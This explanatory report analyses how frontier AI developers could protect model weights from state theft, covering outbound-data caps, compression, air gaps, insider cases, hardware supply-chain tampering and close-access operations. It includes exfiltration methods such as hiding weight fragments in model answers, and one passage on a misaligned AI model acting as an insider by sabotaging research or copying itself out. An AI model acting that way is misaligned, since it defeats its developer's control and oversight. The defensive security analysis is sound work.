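Developers can protect weights by limiting how much data leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) build their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* around this idea. They place every system that can read the weights in a "weight enclave", a small isolated part of the network, and require hardware that caps the speed of outgoing data. An attacker who controlled every computer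 in the enclave still could not exceed the cap. They leave each developer to set a cap that makes theft take too long to be worthwhile.

A cap like this works even if the developer never discovers the intruder or the flaw, but it has to cover every way out. IAPS points out that weights could also leave through the separate networks that operators use to manage their equipment, or through covert channels.

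Compression is the most serious objection. A company that compresses its own model needs the result to run quickly, but a thief can take a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) used this method to compress a small model of 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold. The repair took about 0.01% as much data as the original training, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6%. They think up to 100-fold compression is possible.

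| Outbound limit | 2 terabytes, uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 116 days | 19 days |

A slow theft also gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection per day and T is the number of days. If p is 1% (an invented figure), a thief limited to 100 kilobits per second has a 31% chance of finishing undetected if the weights are compressed 16-fold and an 83% chance if they are compressed 100-fold. Without compression, the chance is practically zero.

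It is unclear how much of this carries over to frontier models. A compressed copy of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters and much less retraining, scored 48.5% on MMLU, compared with about 70% that the developer reported for the original. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, without testing a repaired model. Weights that a developer already stores in a compact format can't be compressed as much further. But there is some sign in their results that larger models are easier to compress, which would help a thief. A cautious developer could assume 100-fold compression and set its cap 100 times lower, if it could still do its legitimate work under that limit.

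A thief could also steal the weights in many small pieces. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls the server, opens fake customer accounts and hides fragments of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. They assume the average user receives about ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A thief with 10,000 accounts who could hide data in a tenth of each answer would get 30 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing 2 terabytes would take over 180 years, or nearly two years with 100-fold compression. But if each account also received one 1-megabyte image a day, the compressed theft would take 19 days.

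This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about rate limits. A tight cap on outgoing data is practical for a research site that sends out little except text, but close to useless for a service that streams video to millions of people.

### Air gaps, and products that cannot have one

The strictest limit is an air gap, which means having no outside connection at all. Thiergart and colleagues require one around the entire network a developer uses to train and run its most sensitive models. That network can span several sites joined by encrypted lines, but each weight enclave must stay within one building. Anything too large for the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. They admit this might make it infeasible to train one model across several locations, and they are unsure whether long-distance lines can be made secure enough against a state.

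An air gap prevents a hacker abroad from logging in and downloading the weights. A state would then need a recruited employee, tampered hardware or a device that bridges the gap.

Closing the network also makes carrying the data out by hand relatively more attractive. Someone who leaves with 2 terabytes on a pocket drive and reaches a safe place an hour later has moved data at 4.4 gigabits per second, 44,000 times faster than a 100-kilobit cap allows. The drives that travel between sites are also a new target for theft, though they are useless without the encryption key. Carrying a drive out is no easier than before, but it accounts for more of the remaining risk. Searches at the door and control over who can copy data to a drive address that risk, but a thicker outer wall would not.

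A developer cannot put an air gap around a model it sells online, because customers' questions have to reach machines that can read the weights. RAND therefore exempts copies in production use from complete isolation, and says more research is needed before developers can serve customers at SL5. In 2024 it judged that standard practice and off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

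The cap is harder to set for a popular service. If 100 million people each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes daily, more than the 2-terabyte model. Spread over 50 sites, that is 60 gigabytes per site per day. A thief who could use one site's entire allowance would need 33 days to copy the uncompressed file. Real thefts would be slower, because doing so would cut off the site's customers and expose the thief.

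A site could tighten the cap without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a site could compress its answers before sending them and lower its cap to match. If the text shrank to a fifth of its size, the 33 days would become 167. The paper also suggests having the most capable models give only very short answers to a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the full reply. RAND recommends developing a sealed device with a narrow interface for AI work, modeled on the modules that banks use to guard encryption keys.

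Isolation suits models that a developer keeps for itself. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose AI does most of the company's research. They expect internal use would then be worth more than sales. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, also describes unreleased models as the more valuable target for China. An air gap could protect such a model from most remote attacks for as long as it stays internal.

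When the developer releases the model, it copies the same weights to servers that customers can reach. From then on, better protection at the isolated site does little to keep those weights from a state that can break into the connected servers. A developer could avoid this by selling only a smaller model derived from its best one and keeping the original at the isolated site.

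## Why do guarded sites still lose secrets to people who work there?

Guards check whether people have permission to enter, and insiders (people with authorized access who steal or help an attacker) already have it. If a developer cuts its most valuable weights off from the internet, a state will depend much more on insiders to get them. US military and intelligence agencies have kept secrets behind guards and on isolated networks for decades but have still lost enormous amounts of data to their own staff.

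### Four thefts from US agencies

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, worked in a SCIF on a US base east of Baghdad. In early 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and sent them to WikiLeaks. She told a military court that she had burned files onto rewritable CDs, taken them to her quarters and loaded them onto her own laptop. Controls on removable media failed because computers holding secrets could write discs and soldiers often brought in music discs. Her method would not work for model weights, since 2 terabytes of weights would fill more than 2,800 CDs.

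Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took 1.5 million documents when he left the country in 2013, according to a House Intelligence Committee review. The committee found that he had used his system administrator access to search colleagues' drives. Snowden called the review distorted, but he wrote in his memoir that he carried files out on memory cards, sometimes in a sock or in his cheek. Nobody was checking what administrators copied. Cards the size of a fingernail now hold a terabyte or more, so this method would work for model weights.

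Exit checks failed to stop Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, from taking classified material home for about two decades. The FBI arrested him in 2016 and seized stacks of paper and about 50 terabytes of digital data from his property, though it is unclear how much of the data was classified. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had given any of it to anyone.

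The best-documented theft is by Joshua Schulte, who wrote hacking tools for the CIA. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, the agency caught him in April 2016 giving himself administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. Managers warned him and took administrator rights away from all the developers, but he had already opened a hidden administrator session. On April 20, after his colleagues had left, he used that session to copy his unit's entire archive of tools from the backups, and then deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

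The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the CIA did not monitor what users did on the network. Staff shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The network nevertheless met every agency requirement of the time. The CIA learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it, and its reviewers admitted that if Schulte had been working for a foreign state, the agency might still have been unaware of the theft.

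Schulte had at most 15 days to send the files before he wiped his home computer. He could easily have sent 180 gigabytes in that time, which requires about 1.1 megabits per second. Sending 34 terabytes requires about 210 megabits per second, which is implausible over the anonymizing software he used, so the amount that reached WikiLeaks was probably much closer to 180 gigabytes. The CIA also judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks never received a folder holding the final versions of the tools. That folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. This is some evidence that a file's size protects it. But a thief working for a state could hand over the drive instead of sending the files online. At 400 megabytes per second, a common speed for an external drive, copying 2 terabytes takes 83 minutes.

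### The Google case

In the best-known insider case at an AI company, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took no weights, but he did take trade secrets about the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He pasted the contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade Google's data-leak detection.

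Google had guards across its campus, cameras on most entrances, badge readers and a rule that employees escort their guests. These measures did not address Ding's uploading of documents that his job entitled him to read. Google also compared where employees badged in with where they logged in, and limited network access from China. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days to make it look as if he was at work.

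Google noticed a new batch of uploads that month. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Unlike the CIA, Google had the logs it needed to reconstruct its loss, but nobody had looked at them closely enough.

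In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge had thrown out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but had upheld the trade secret counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the state. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according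 to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

The case is therefore good evidence that an employee can take an AI company's secrets for a year without anyone noticing. But we can learn little from it about what states do, or about the theft of terabytes of data, which is too much to paste into a notes application.

### How states get an insider

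The simplest way to get secrets out of a guarded site is to pay someone who works there. Prosecutors accused Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, of selling defense information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, and a jury convicted him of espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years*. That sum would not tempt many engineers at a frontier AI company, but a state-level attacker could have a budget of up to $1 billion, and a bribe a thousand times as large would use only 1.2% of that.

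Insiders can sell secrets to brokers as well as to spies. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, describes US sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian broker, over the theft and resale of American hacking tools. Peter Williams, an executive at the defense contractor L3Harris, had pleaded guilty to stealing such tools and selling them to a Russian broker. States can also recruit insiders by offering to advance their careers. Ding applied to one of the Chinese talent programs that, according to the Department of Justice, give people working abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space in return for bringing their knowledge to China.

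A state can also get its own agent hired. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. It noticed when the new employee's laptop began loading malware. A frontier developer would presumably vet anyone with access to its weights more carefully, but a leading intelligence agency can create a more convincing false history than North Korean job seekers usually have, or recruit a real graduate years before they apply.

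Coercion is harder to guard against. A state can threaten an employee's relatives if they live within its reach, or threaten to expose an affair or a debt. An employee in that position may be loyal and have a clean record, so a background check would find nothing. Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, since Manning, Snowden, Martin and Schulte were all US citizens.

A recruited employee can help hackers steal the weights instead of carrying them out. The employee can tell the hackers how the network is laid out, approve a change that weakens its security, or bring in a device, which a recruited engineer reportedly did at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Schulte's unit at the CIA built tools for operations in which someone with access to the target's network helps the hackers.

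The variety of these methods may help explain why the experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a major risk. In the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants rated human intelligence attacks and exploiting personnel weaknesses as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs, though they were judging the theft of know-how, not weights.

### What physical measures could have done

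A stronger outer wall would have stopped none of the five thefts. Physical measures aimed at people with badges might have stopped some. These include bans on personal devices, exit searches, escorts, and two-person rules, which forbid anyone to work alone with sensitive equipment.

| Case | How the data left | Device ban or exit search | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Rewritable CDs | Probably, if guards had enforced it | Probably, if a second person had to approve copying |
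| Snowden | Memory cards, by his own account | Only with very thorough searches | Probably |
| Martin | Paper and digital media, over two decades | Probably, given so many trips | Unclear |
| Schulte | Unknown medium, then his home internet connection | Possibly | Probably, because he waited until he was alone |
| Ding | Uploads from a company laptop | No | No |

Insider controls of this kind would have had a fair chance of stopping the theft in four of the five cases, so the thefts are evidence for spending on supervision rather than perimeters. Escorts would not have helped in any case, because all five thieves were staff who didn't need one. Escorts matter for visitors and repair technicians.

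Exit searches are good at catching people who steal often. Suppose a random search has a 2% chance of catching a thief on any one trip (an invented figure). Someone who makes 100 trips then has an 87% chance of being caught, but a thief who wants weights needs only one trip with one small drive, and so faces only the 2% chance. Martin stole habitually and got away with it for two decades, so his real chance of being caught on each trip must have been tiny. A developer can do better than searches by removing or blocking the ports on machines that can read the weights, which also stops someone from using a memory card that a guard would miss.

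Two-person rules only work if the second person understands what the first is doing. Manning copied files in a SCIF full of colleagues. By her own account, she mouthed along to a Lady Gaga song as she did it, and nobody noticed. Schulte's colleagues were developers, so they might have recognized an attempt to break into the backups. A guard watching a technician probably couldn't tell a legitimate repair from a malicious one.

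The NSA turned to the same measures after the Snowden leaks. In 2013 its director announced a two-person rule for system administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%. Three years later the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with special access to its systems, consistently locked its server racks or fully deployed software to monitor those users. The NSA fell short despite decades of experience, a huge budget and a recent scandal. An AI company that has to compete for staff and release models quickly would probably find such rules harder to enforce.

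The table also relies on hindsight. An employee who knew that two people had to approve every copy would have tried another method, and a better one if an intelligence agency had trained them. Manning, Snowden and Schulte became famous because their documents were published, whereas insiders who steal for a state have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The known cases therefore probably make insiders look easier to catch than they are.

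### Vetting, and who can do it

Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard divides staff into five sensitivity levels based on their access to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. Employees at the lowest level undergo basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, investigators interview both the employee and the people who vouch for them. Monitoring intensifies with access, and the most trusted staff accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

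Only people at the fifth level may go unescorted into areas where machines process protected information, and even they must work in pairs. Two people must also authorize critical operations on the protected models. Requiring the second authorization in software would stop an administrator from acting alone at a keyboard, and requiring a second person in the room would make it harder to plug in a drive.

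Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether private vetting can be enough. A company can't search classified intelligence records for a candidate's foreign contacts, and US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that some measures at the highest levels, including vetting to government standards, may be impossible without the government's help.

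Government vetting would help but would not solve the problem. Manning, Snowden, Martin and Schulte all held clearances. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while doing so. Millions of Americans have held clearances and very few have stolen anything, so the screening may still be quite good. But it checks a person's past, and Schulte's grievance against the CIA grew out of a dispute with a colleague years after he started working there. His managers knew about both the dispute and his abuse of administrator rights. The CIA's reviewers said the agency failed to put such signs together because medical staff, human resources, security and line managers coordinated poorly.

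### How many people should be able to read the weights?

If each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year (an invented figure), a company with 1,000 such people has a 63% chance of a theft that year. Halving each person's chance through better vetting would lower this to 39%, while cutting the number of people to 50 instead would lower it to 4.9%. This supports limiting access to a few dozen people, as some RAND experts would.

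The calculation fits people who steal on their own initiative, but a state chooses whom to approach. If it can approach 20 employees a year and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, it has an 18% chance of recruiting someone, whether the company has 1,000 people with access or 50. Cutting access would reduce the number it could approach only if fewer than 20 people were left. With a short list, the state also knows exactly whom to watch. But the company can supervise 50 people closely, investigate their backgrounds in depth, and ask how they are coping with debts or threats, which it can't afford to do for 1,000.

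Such a deep cut in access is more workable if it limits who can copy the weights rather than who can use the model. Most staff don't need to read the full weights, so a company could let thousands of employees use the model through an interface that returns its answers but can't release the weight file, while only a few could copy it. The hardest cases are researchers who study a model's internal workings and engineers who repair failed training runs, because their work can require direct contact with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would keep such work inside the weight enclaves and run only approved code there, which would slow it down. Some of that research is meant to make models safer, so the delay would set back safety work as well as commercial work.

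Reducing the number of people with access would also help against hackers, who would have fewer accounts and laptops to steal credentials from. A stronger perimeter protects against neither insiders nor hackers. In the worked example with weak defenses, halving the insider's chance of success would lower the overall risk from 0.748 to 0.694, while closing the physical route completely would lower it only to 0.72. With strong defenses elsewhere, closing the physical route would help more, lowering the risk from 0.228 to 0.143, compared with 0.208 for halving the insider's chance. Most developers are probably closer to the weak case, and changing permissions costs far less than rebuilding a campus.

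An AI model with access permissions can also be an insider. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their draft does not yet include measures specific to that threat, though many of the defenses against states would also apply. A developer that cut its human readers to 30 but gave thousands of AI agents credentials for the enclave would still have thousands of potential insiders, and background checks and searches at the door would not work on them.

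## Can tampered equipment get past a guarded perimeter?

Guards at a data center have to let in the servers that the company ordered. If a state has altered one of those servers on its way to the site, the company's own staff will carry it inside and connect it to the network. Security specialists call this a hardware supply-chain attack. States have used it successfully against embassies and foreign governments, though no one is publicly known to have stolen an AI model this way.

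### Where a state can alter equipment

An attacker can build a weakness into a machine's design, change a part at the factory, or tamper with the machine during shipping. Construction workers can hide devices in the building itself. Spare parts keep arriving after the site opens, and AI data centers need many. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, notes that hardware at such sites fails daily and sometimes hourly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing, hardware problems interrupted training about six times a day. At the same rate, a campus with 200,000 accelerators would have more than 70 faults a day, and many would need a technician to install a replacement part.

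| Stage | What an attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build in a weakness before production starts | Crypto AG's encryption machines |
| Manufacture | Add a component or alter a chip | Bloomberg's disputed report about server chips |
| Shipping | Open the box, fit an implant and reseal it | The Moscow typewriters; NSA interception of routers |
| Construction | Hide devices in walls and floors | The new US embassy building in Moscow |
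| Repair | Fit an altered part during a service visit | A camera in a Soviet embassy's copier |

In a colocation center, where several companies rent space in one building, other tenants' equipment also passes through the guarded perimeter. According to Lawfare, more than 90% of the world's public data centers are colocation centers, and spies inside one could alter hardware or plant a device nearby.

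### The typewriters at the Moscow embassy

In 1984 the NSA discovered that Soviet intelligence had bugged 16 IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the agency's history of the case, explains how the bugs worked. Each bug was inside a metal bar that looked solid. Sensors in the bar detected the movements of the arms that positioned the typing ball, and these movements differed from character to character. The bug stored up to eight characters, then sent them in a short radio burst to a nearby listening post.

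The operation ran for about eight years after the first bugged typewriter was shipped to Moscow in 1976. US Marines guarded the embassy, but the Soviets probably never had to get past them. Maneki concludes that Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the bugs while Soviet customs officials had the typewriters. A skilled technician could have done it in half an hour.

American inspectors had looked for bugs. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters but x-rayed only the motor and some electrical parts, assuming that a bug would have to draw power from them, but the bugs of that period ran on batteries. Much of the inspectors' radio equipment dated from the 1950s and could miss very short transmissions. The bugs also transmitted in the same band as Soviet television stations, and the Soviets could switch them off during an inspection.

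According to the Crypto Museum, the NSA began its own search only after French intelligence found a bug in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983. The NSA then replaced about 10 tons of US embassy equipment and brought 11 tons home. About 25 people worked six days a week, comparing x-rays of each item with x-rays of a clean one. The technician who found the first bug in that search attributed it to luck.

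### Walls, routers and encryption machines

Soviet intelligence also compromised the embassy's new building before the Americans moved in. Construction started in 1979. Most of the workers were Soviet, and they cast concrete sections off-site, where the Americans could not see them. Maneki describes the building as riddled with bugs. The United States halted the work in 1985, and American workers eventually replaced the top floors with secure ones. The building opened in 2000.

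The United States has tampered with shipments too. An NSA manager described the practice in an internal report from June 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. The agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, fitted implants at a secret location, repacked the boxes and sent them on. The manager rated these operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit. One implant, in equipment bound for Syria's state telecom company, first connected back to the NSA after several months. Cisco, whose packaging appeared in a leaked photograph, protested to President Obama and later offered to ship sensitive orders to addresses with no visible link to the customer.

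In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The two agencies had many of its machines designed with encryption they could break. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020, using internal CIA and German histories. The rigged machines needed no hidden transmitter, because the customers sent out the weakly encrypted messages themselves.

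The copier case is less well documented. According to a Xerox engineer who worked on it, the CIA had a repairman hide a camera in the copier at the Soviet embassy in Washington in the 1960s. The repairman collected the film on later service visits.

The best-known allegation about servers is unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 unnamed sources, reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story and published a follow-up in 2021, but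 nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, so the story is poor evidence that China has done this. The NSA report is much better evidence that a capable state can tamper with hardware.

### What a state would alter on an AI campus

Accelerators are the most valuable target, because they process unencrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies the chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. But only a few factories can make these chips, and secretly changing such a complex design would be difficult even for a state.

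The baseboard management controller is probably an easier target. This small processor on a server's motherboard lets administrators monitor, restart and update the machine remotely, and it works independently of the server's operating system. NIST notes that it can change startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* includes these controllers among the components whose compromise can spread across a cluster.

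An altered cable or piece of network equipment could copy any unencrypted data that passes through it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators to encrypt the data they send each other.

Electrical transformers and cooling pumps never handle the weights, so tampering with them is mainly useful for sabotage, though their controllers could give hackers a foothold if those controllers share a network with more sensitive systems. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* also mentions fire suppression and access control as neglected targets. A tampered badge reader could unlock a door for a thief.

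### How risky are Chinese-made components?

The most alarming account is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They interviewed over 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces personnel. Data center builders and operators told them that supply chains were badly strained. The brothers also report that some critical components come only from Chinese companies, and that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controller chips.

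Harris and Harris give less evidence for their claims about tampering. They state that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics, but they link to a news story rather than their own findings. They write that we "should expect" ASPEED to be a Chinese target already, but they identify no compromised controller. They withheld the tampering techniques that their sources described, so readers cannot judge them. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds that the brothers heard of one attack on an AI data center that stole intellectual property, and of a failed attack on a component at another. Perrigo does not mention tampered equipment in either case.

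IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, is more measured. It calls Chinese-made hardware "especially risky" but says products from elsewhere may also be susceptible, and it recommends that governments find out which components come from China and move production of them elsewhere. The claim that Chinese-made hardware is riskier is also an inference, but a reasonable one, since a government that can give orders to a manufacturer does not need to intercept a shipment. Still, buying American would not have helped in two of the best-documented cases, because the tampering happened after the equipment left IBM and Cisco, which are both American companies.

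US policy has concentrated on the electricity grid. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission restricted foreign-made power inverters, which convert between direct and alternating current. Less than a month later it narrowed the rule to inverters that work in parallel with the grid, according to Casper (2026) in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*. That probably exempts most backup power equipment inside data centers. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that models the commission had already approved can stay on sale. Days later, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) banned the acquisition of foreign-made equipment for managing electricity and warned of digital backdoors, according to Greig (2026) in *White House bans foreign-made equipment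 for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns*. None of these measures covers servers altered in transit.

### Defenses, and 200,000 parts to check

Sealed shipping is the best-tested defense. For its Moscow shipment, the NSA packed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce, closed the crates with microscopically marked staples, and put light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened the door. Cleared couriers traveled with the cargo. As far as the NSA knows, nobody tampered with the shipment. A developer could do the same for its most sensitive machines, but seals don't help if a machine was tampered with before it was packed.

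Inspection is hard to scale up. The 11 tons of equipment that the NSA brought home weighed about as much as seven modern AI racks, each with 72 accelerators. A campus with 200,000 accelerators would have nearly 2,800 such racks. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and inspect critical hardware before use and periodically afterward, with methods such as x-rays and electrical tests.

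Random sampling is good at catching mass tampering but poor at catching a few carefully chosen machines. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1% of 200,000 accelerators and always recognize an altered one, which is optimistic. If a state has altered 1,000 of them at the factory, the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one. Their chance falls to 18% if it has altered 20, and to 1% if it has altered only one. A developer can make careful targeting harder by hiding who is buying and by deciding at random, after delivery, which machines will hold the weights.

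Some alterations are almost impossible to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip's random number generator by changing only the electrical properties of a few transistors. Their altered design still passed its built-in tests. Its keys appeared to have 128 bits of randomness but could have as few as 32, leaving an attacker about 4 billion possibilities to try. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but they had to take the chip apart first.

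Firmware checks take less work, because a computer can run them on every machine. A trusted chip verifies the maker's digital signature before the firmware runs, so altered firmware will not start. But the check fails if the attacker has stolen the maker's signing key or altered the trusted chip, and it does not detect an extra component that does not change the firmware.

Developers can also mix suppliers, but this helps only in some arrangements. Thiergart and colleagues require every line between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different company. If each supplier has an independent 10% chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that both are is 1%. But if a developer buys half its servers from each supplier, and an attacker needs only one bad server, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one supplier is compromised, which is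 19%. The protection from using two encryption devices also depends on the suppliers being independent. In 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that a second Swiss encryption company, Omnisec, had also sold manipulated devices.

One former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to final installation. No AI developer could do that, and there is little official guidance on alternatives. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that NIST has left the supply chain, along with perimeters, power and cooling, to a related initiative.

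### Does tampering count as a physical attack?

Both sides of the dispute can cite these cases. The typewriters and routers came in through the front door, which people who doubt the value of perimeters can use as evidence. People who think physical access undermines everything else can reply that somebody had to physically open each typewriter to tamper with it. RAND avoids the problem by scoring supply-chain attacks separately from physical ones.

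For a developer deciding what to buy, where the tampering happens matters more. Someone alters the equipment at a factory, a customs warehouse or a loading dock before it reaches the campus, so a stronger fence there would not prevent it. Sealed shipping, guarded storage and inspection on arrival are forms of physical protection that do address this route. The cases therefore support spending on physical protection, but not on the perimeter.

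In the earlier example of a planted device, hackers had a 0.05 chance of success on their own and a 0.4 chance with a device inside. If a state has a 0.2 chance of getting an altered server delivered, and no other way to plant a device, the hackers' overall chance becomes (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12, however good the fence is.

### What can an implant do if it cannot send anything out?

Most of the implants in these cases needed a way to communicate. The typewriter bugs used radio, and the NSA's implants contacted the agency over the internet. An air gap would prevent an implant that relies on the internet from contacting its makers or receiving new instructions. Thiergart and colleagues would also ban wireless devices and put the machines that process the most sensitive models in shielded racks, which weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion.

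The size of the weights makes them much harder to steal with an implant. The typewriter bugs encoded each character in four bits, so a fast typist produced about 20 bits per second. At that rate, sending 2 terabytes would take 25,000 years. A modern implant could be millions of times faster, but transmission at that speed would be much easier to detect. If isolation reduced the hackers' chance of success with a device from 0.4 to 0.06, their overall chance would fall from 0.12 to 0.052, almost as low as if no device could get in. Blocking the ways data can leave may therefore be a better use of resources than trying to find every altered part.

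Secrets much smaller than the weights are harder to protect. An encryption key is typically 256 bits long, and even the typewriter bug could have sent one in 13 seconds. No practical limit on outgoing data would stop a key from getting out. A thief with the key could read a stolen backup or one of the encrypted drives that travel between sites. An altered encryption device might not need to send the key if it encrypted the data weakly, as Crypto AG's machines did. A state could also tamper with the hardware that enforces the limit on outgoing data, so a cautious developer would put two such devices from different makers in series.

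An implant can also store the data it collects until someone removes the device, as the camera in the copier did. An AI campus has dozens of faults a day, so broken parts regularly leave the site as new ones arrive. A failed component returned to its manufacturer for repair could contain a hidden memory chip with a copy of the weights, and neither an air gap nor shielding would stop the chip from leaving. Developers can prevent this by destroying failed parts from the most sensitive machines on site, though they would lose some warranty refunds.

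## When do intelligence agencies send people close to a target?

An agency that cannot get an altered machine delivered can still send its own people. A close-access operation puts a person or a device in or near a target to reach its information. It usually costs more than hacking and exposes officers to arrest. As far as the public record shows, agencies mostly send people when they cannot get what they want from a distance, but the record is thin, and much of it comes from operations that went wrong.

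### What a visit adds to hacking

A person on site can bridge an air gap by plugging a device into the computer, which a hacker abroad cannot do. In January 2014 The New York Times reported that the NSA had used small radio transmitters since at least 2008 to reach computers with no internet connection. In most cases a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user first had to put the hardware into the machine.

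Agencies also send people to intercept wireless signals, such as an office's Wi-Fi, which can be picked up from a nearby parking lot but not from another country. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a post on a blog about signals intelligence, describes close-access work as ranging from setting up a microphone near a building to collecting the stray signals that computers give off.

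A person at a keyboard can also use a computer that its owner has already unlocked. According to documents Joshua Schulte leaked, CIA officers could order tools for such visits on a standard form.

### The Special Collection Service

The CIA and the NSA jointly run a permanent organization for this work, the Special Collection Service, whose units operate covertly from US diplomatic buildings. The same post explains that the CIA's specialists get physical access or recruit people, and the NSA's handle the interception equipment. James Bamford's history of the NSA, *Body of Secrets* (2001), similarly describes the work as putting eavesdropping equipment in hard-to-reach places and recruiting foreign communications staff.

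The US government has said little about the service, so most of the detail comes from journalists and Edward Snowden's leak. A 2010 slide that Der Spiegel published in 2013 listed about 80 locations worldwide. According to another leaked document, most diplomats at an embassy do not know what the unit there really does, and units sometimes hide their antennas in false architectural features or rooftop maintenance sheds.

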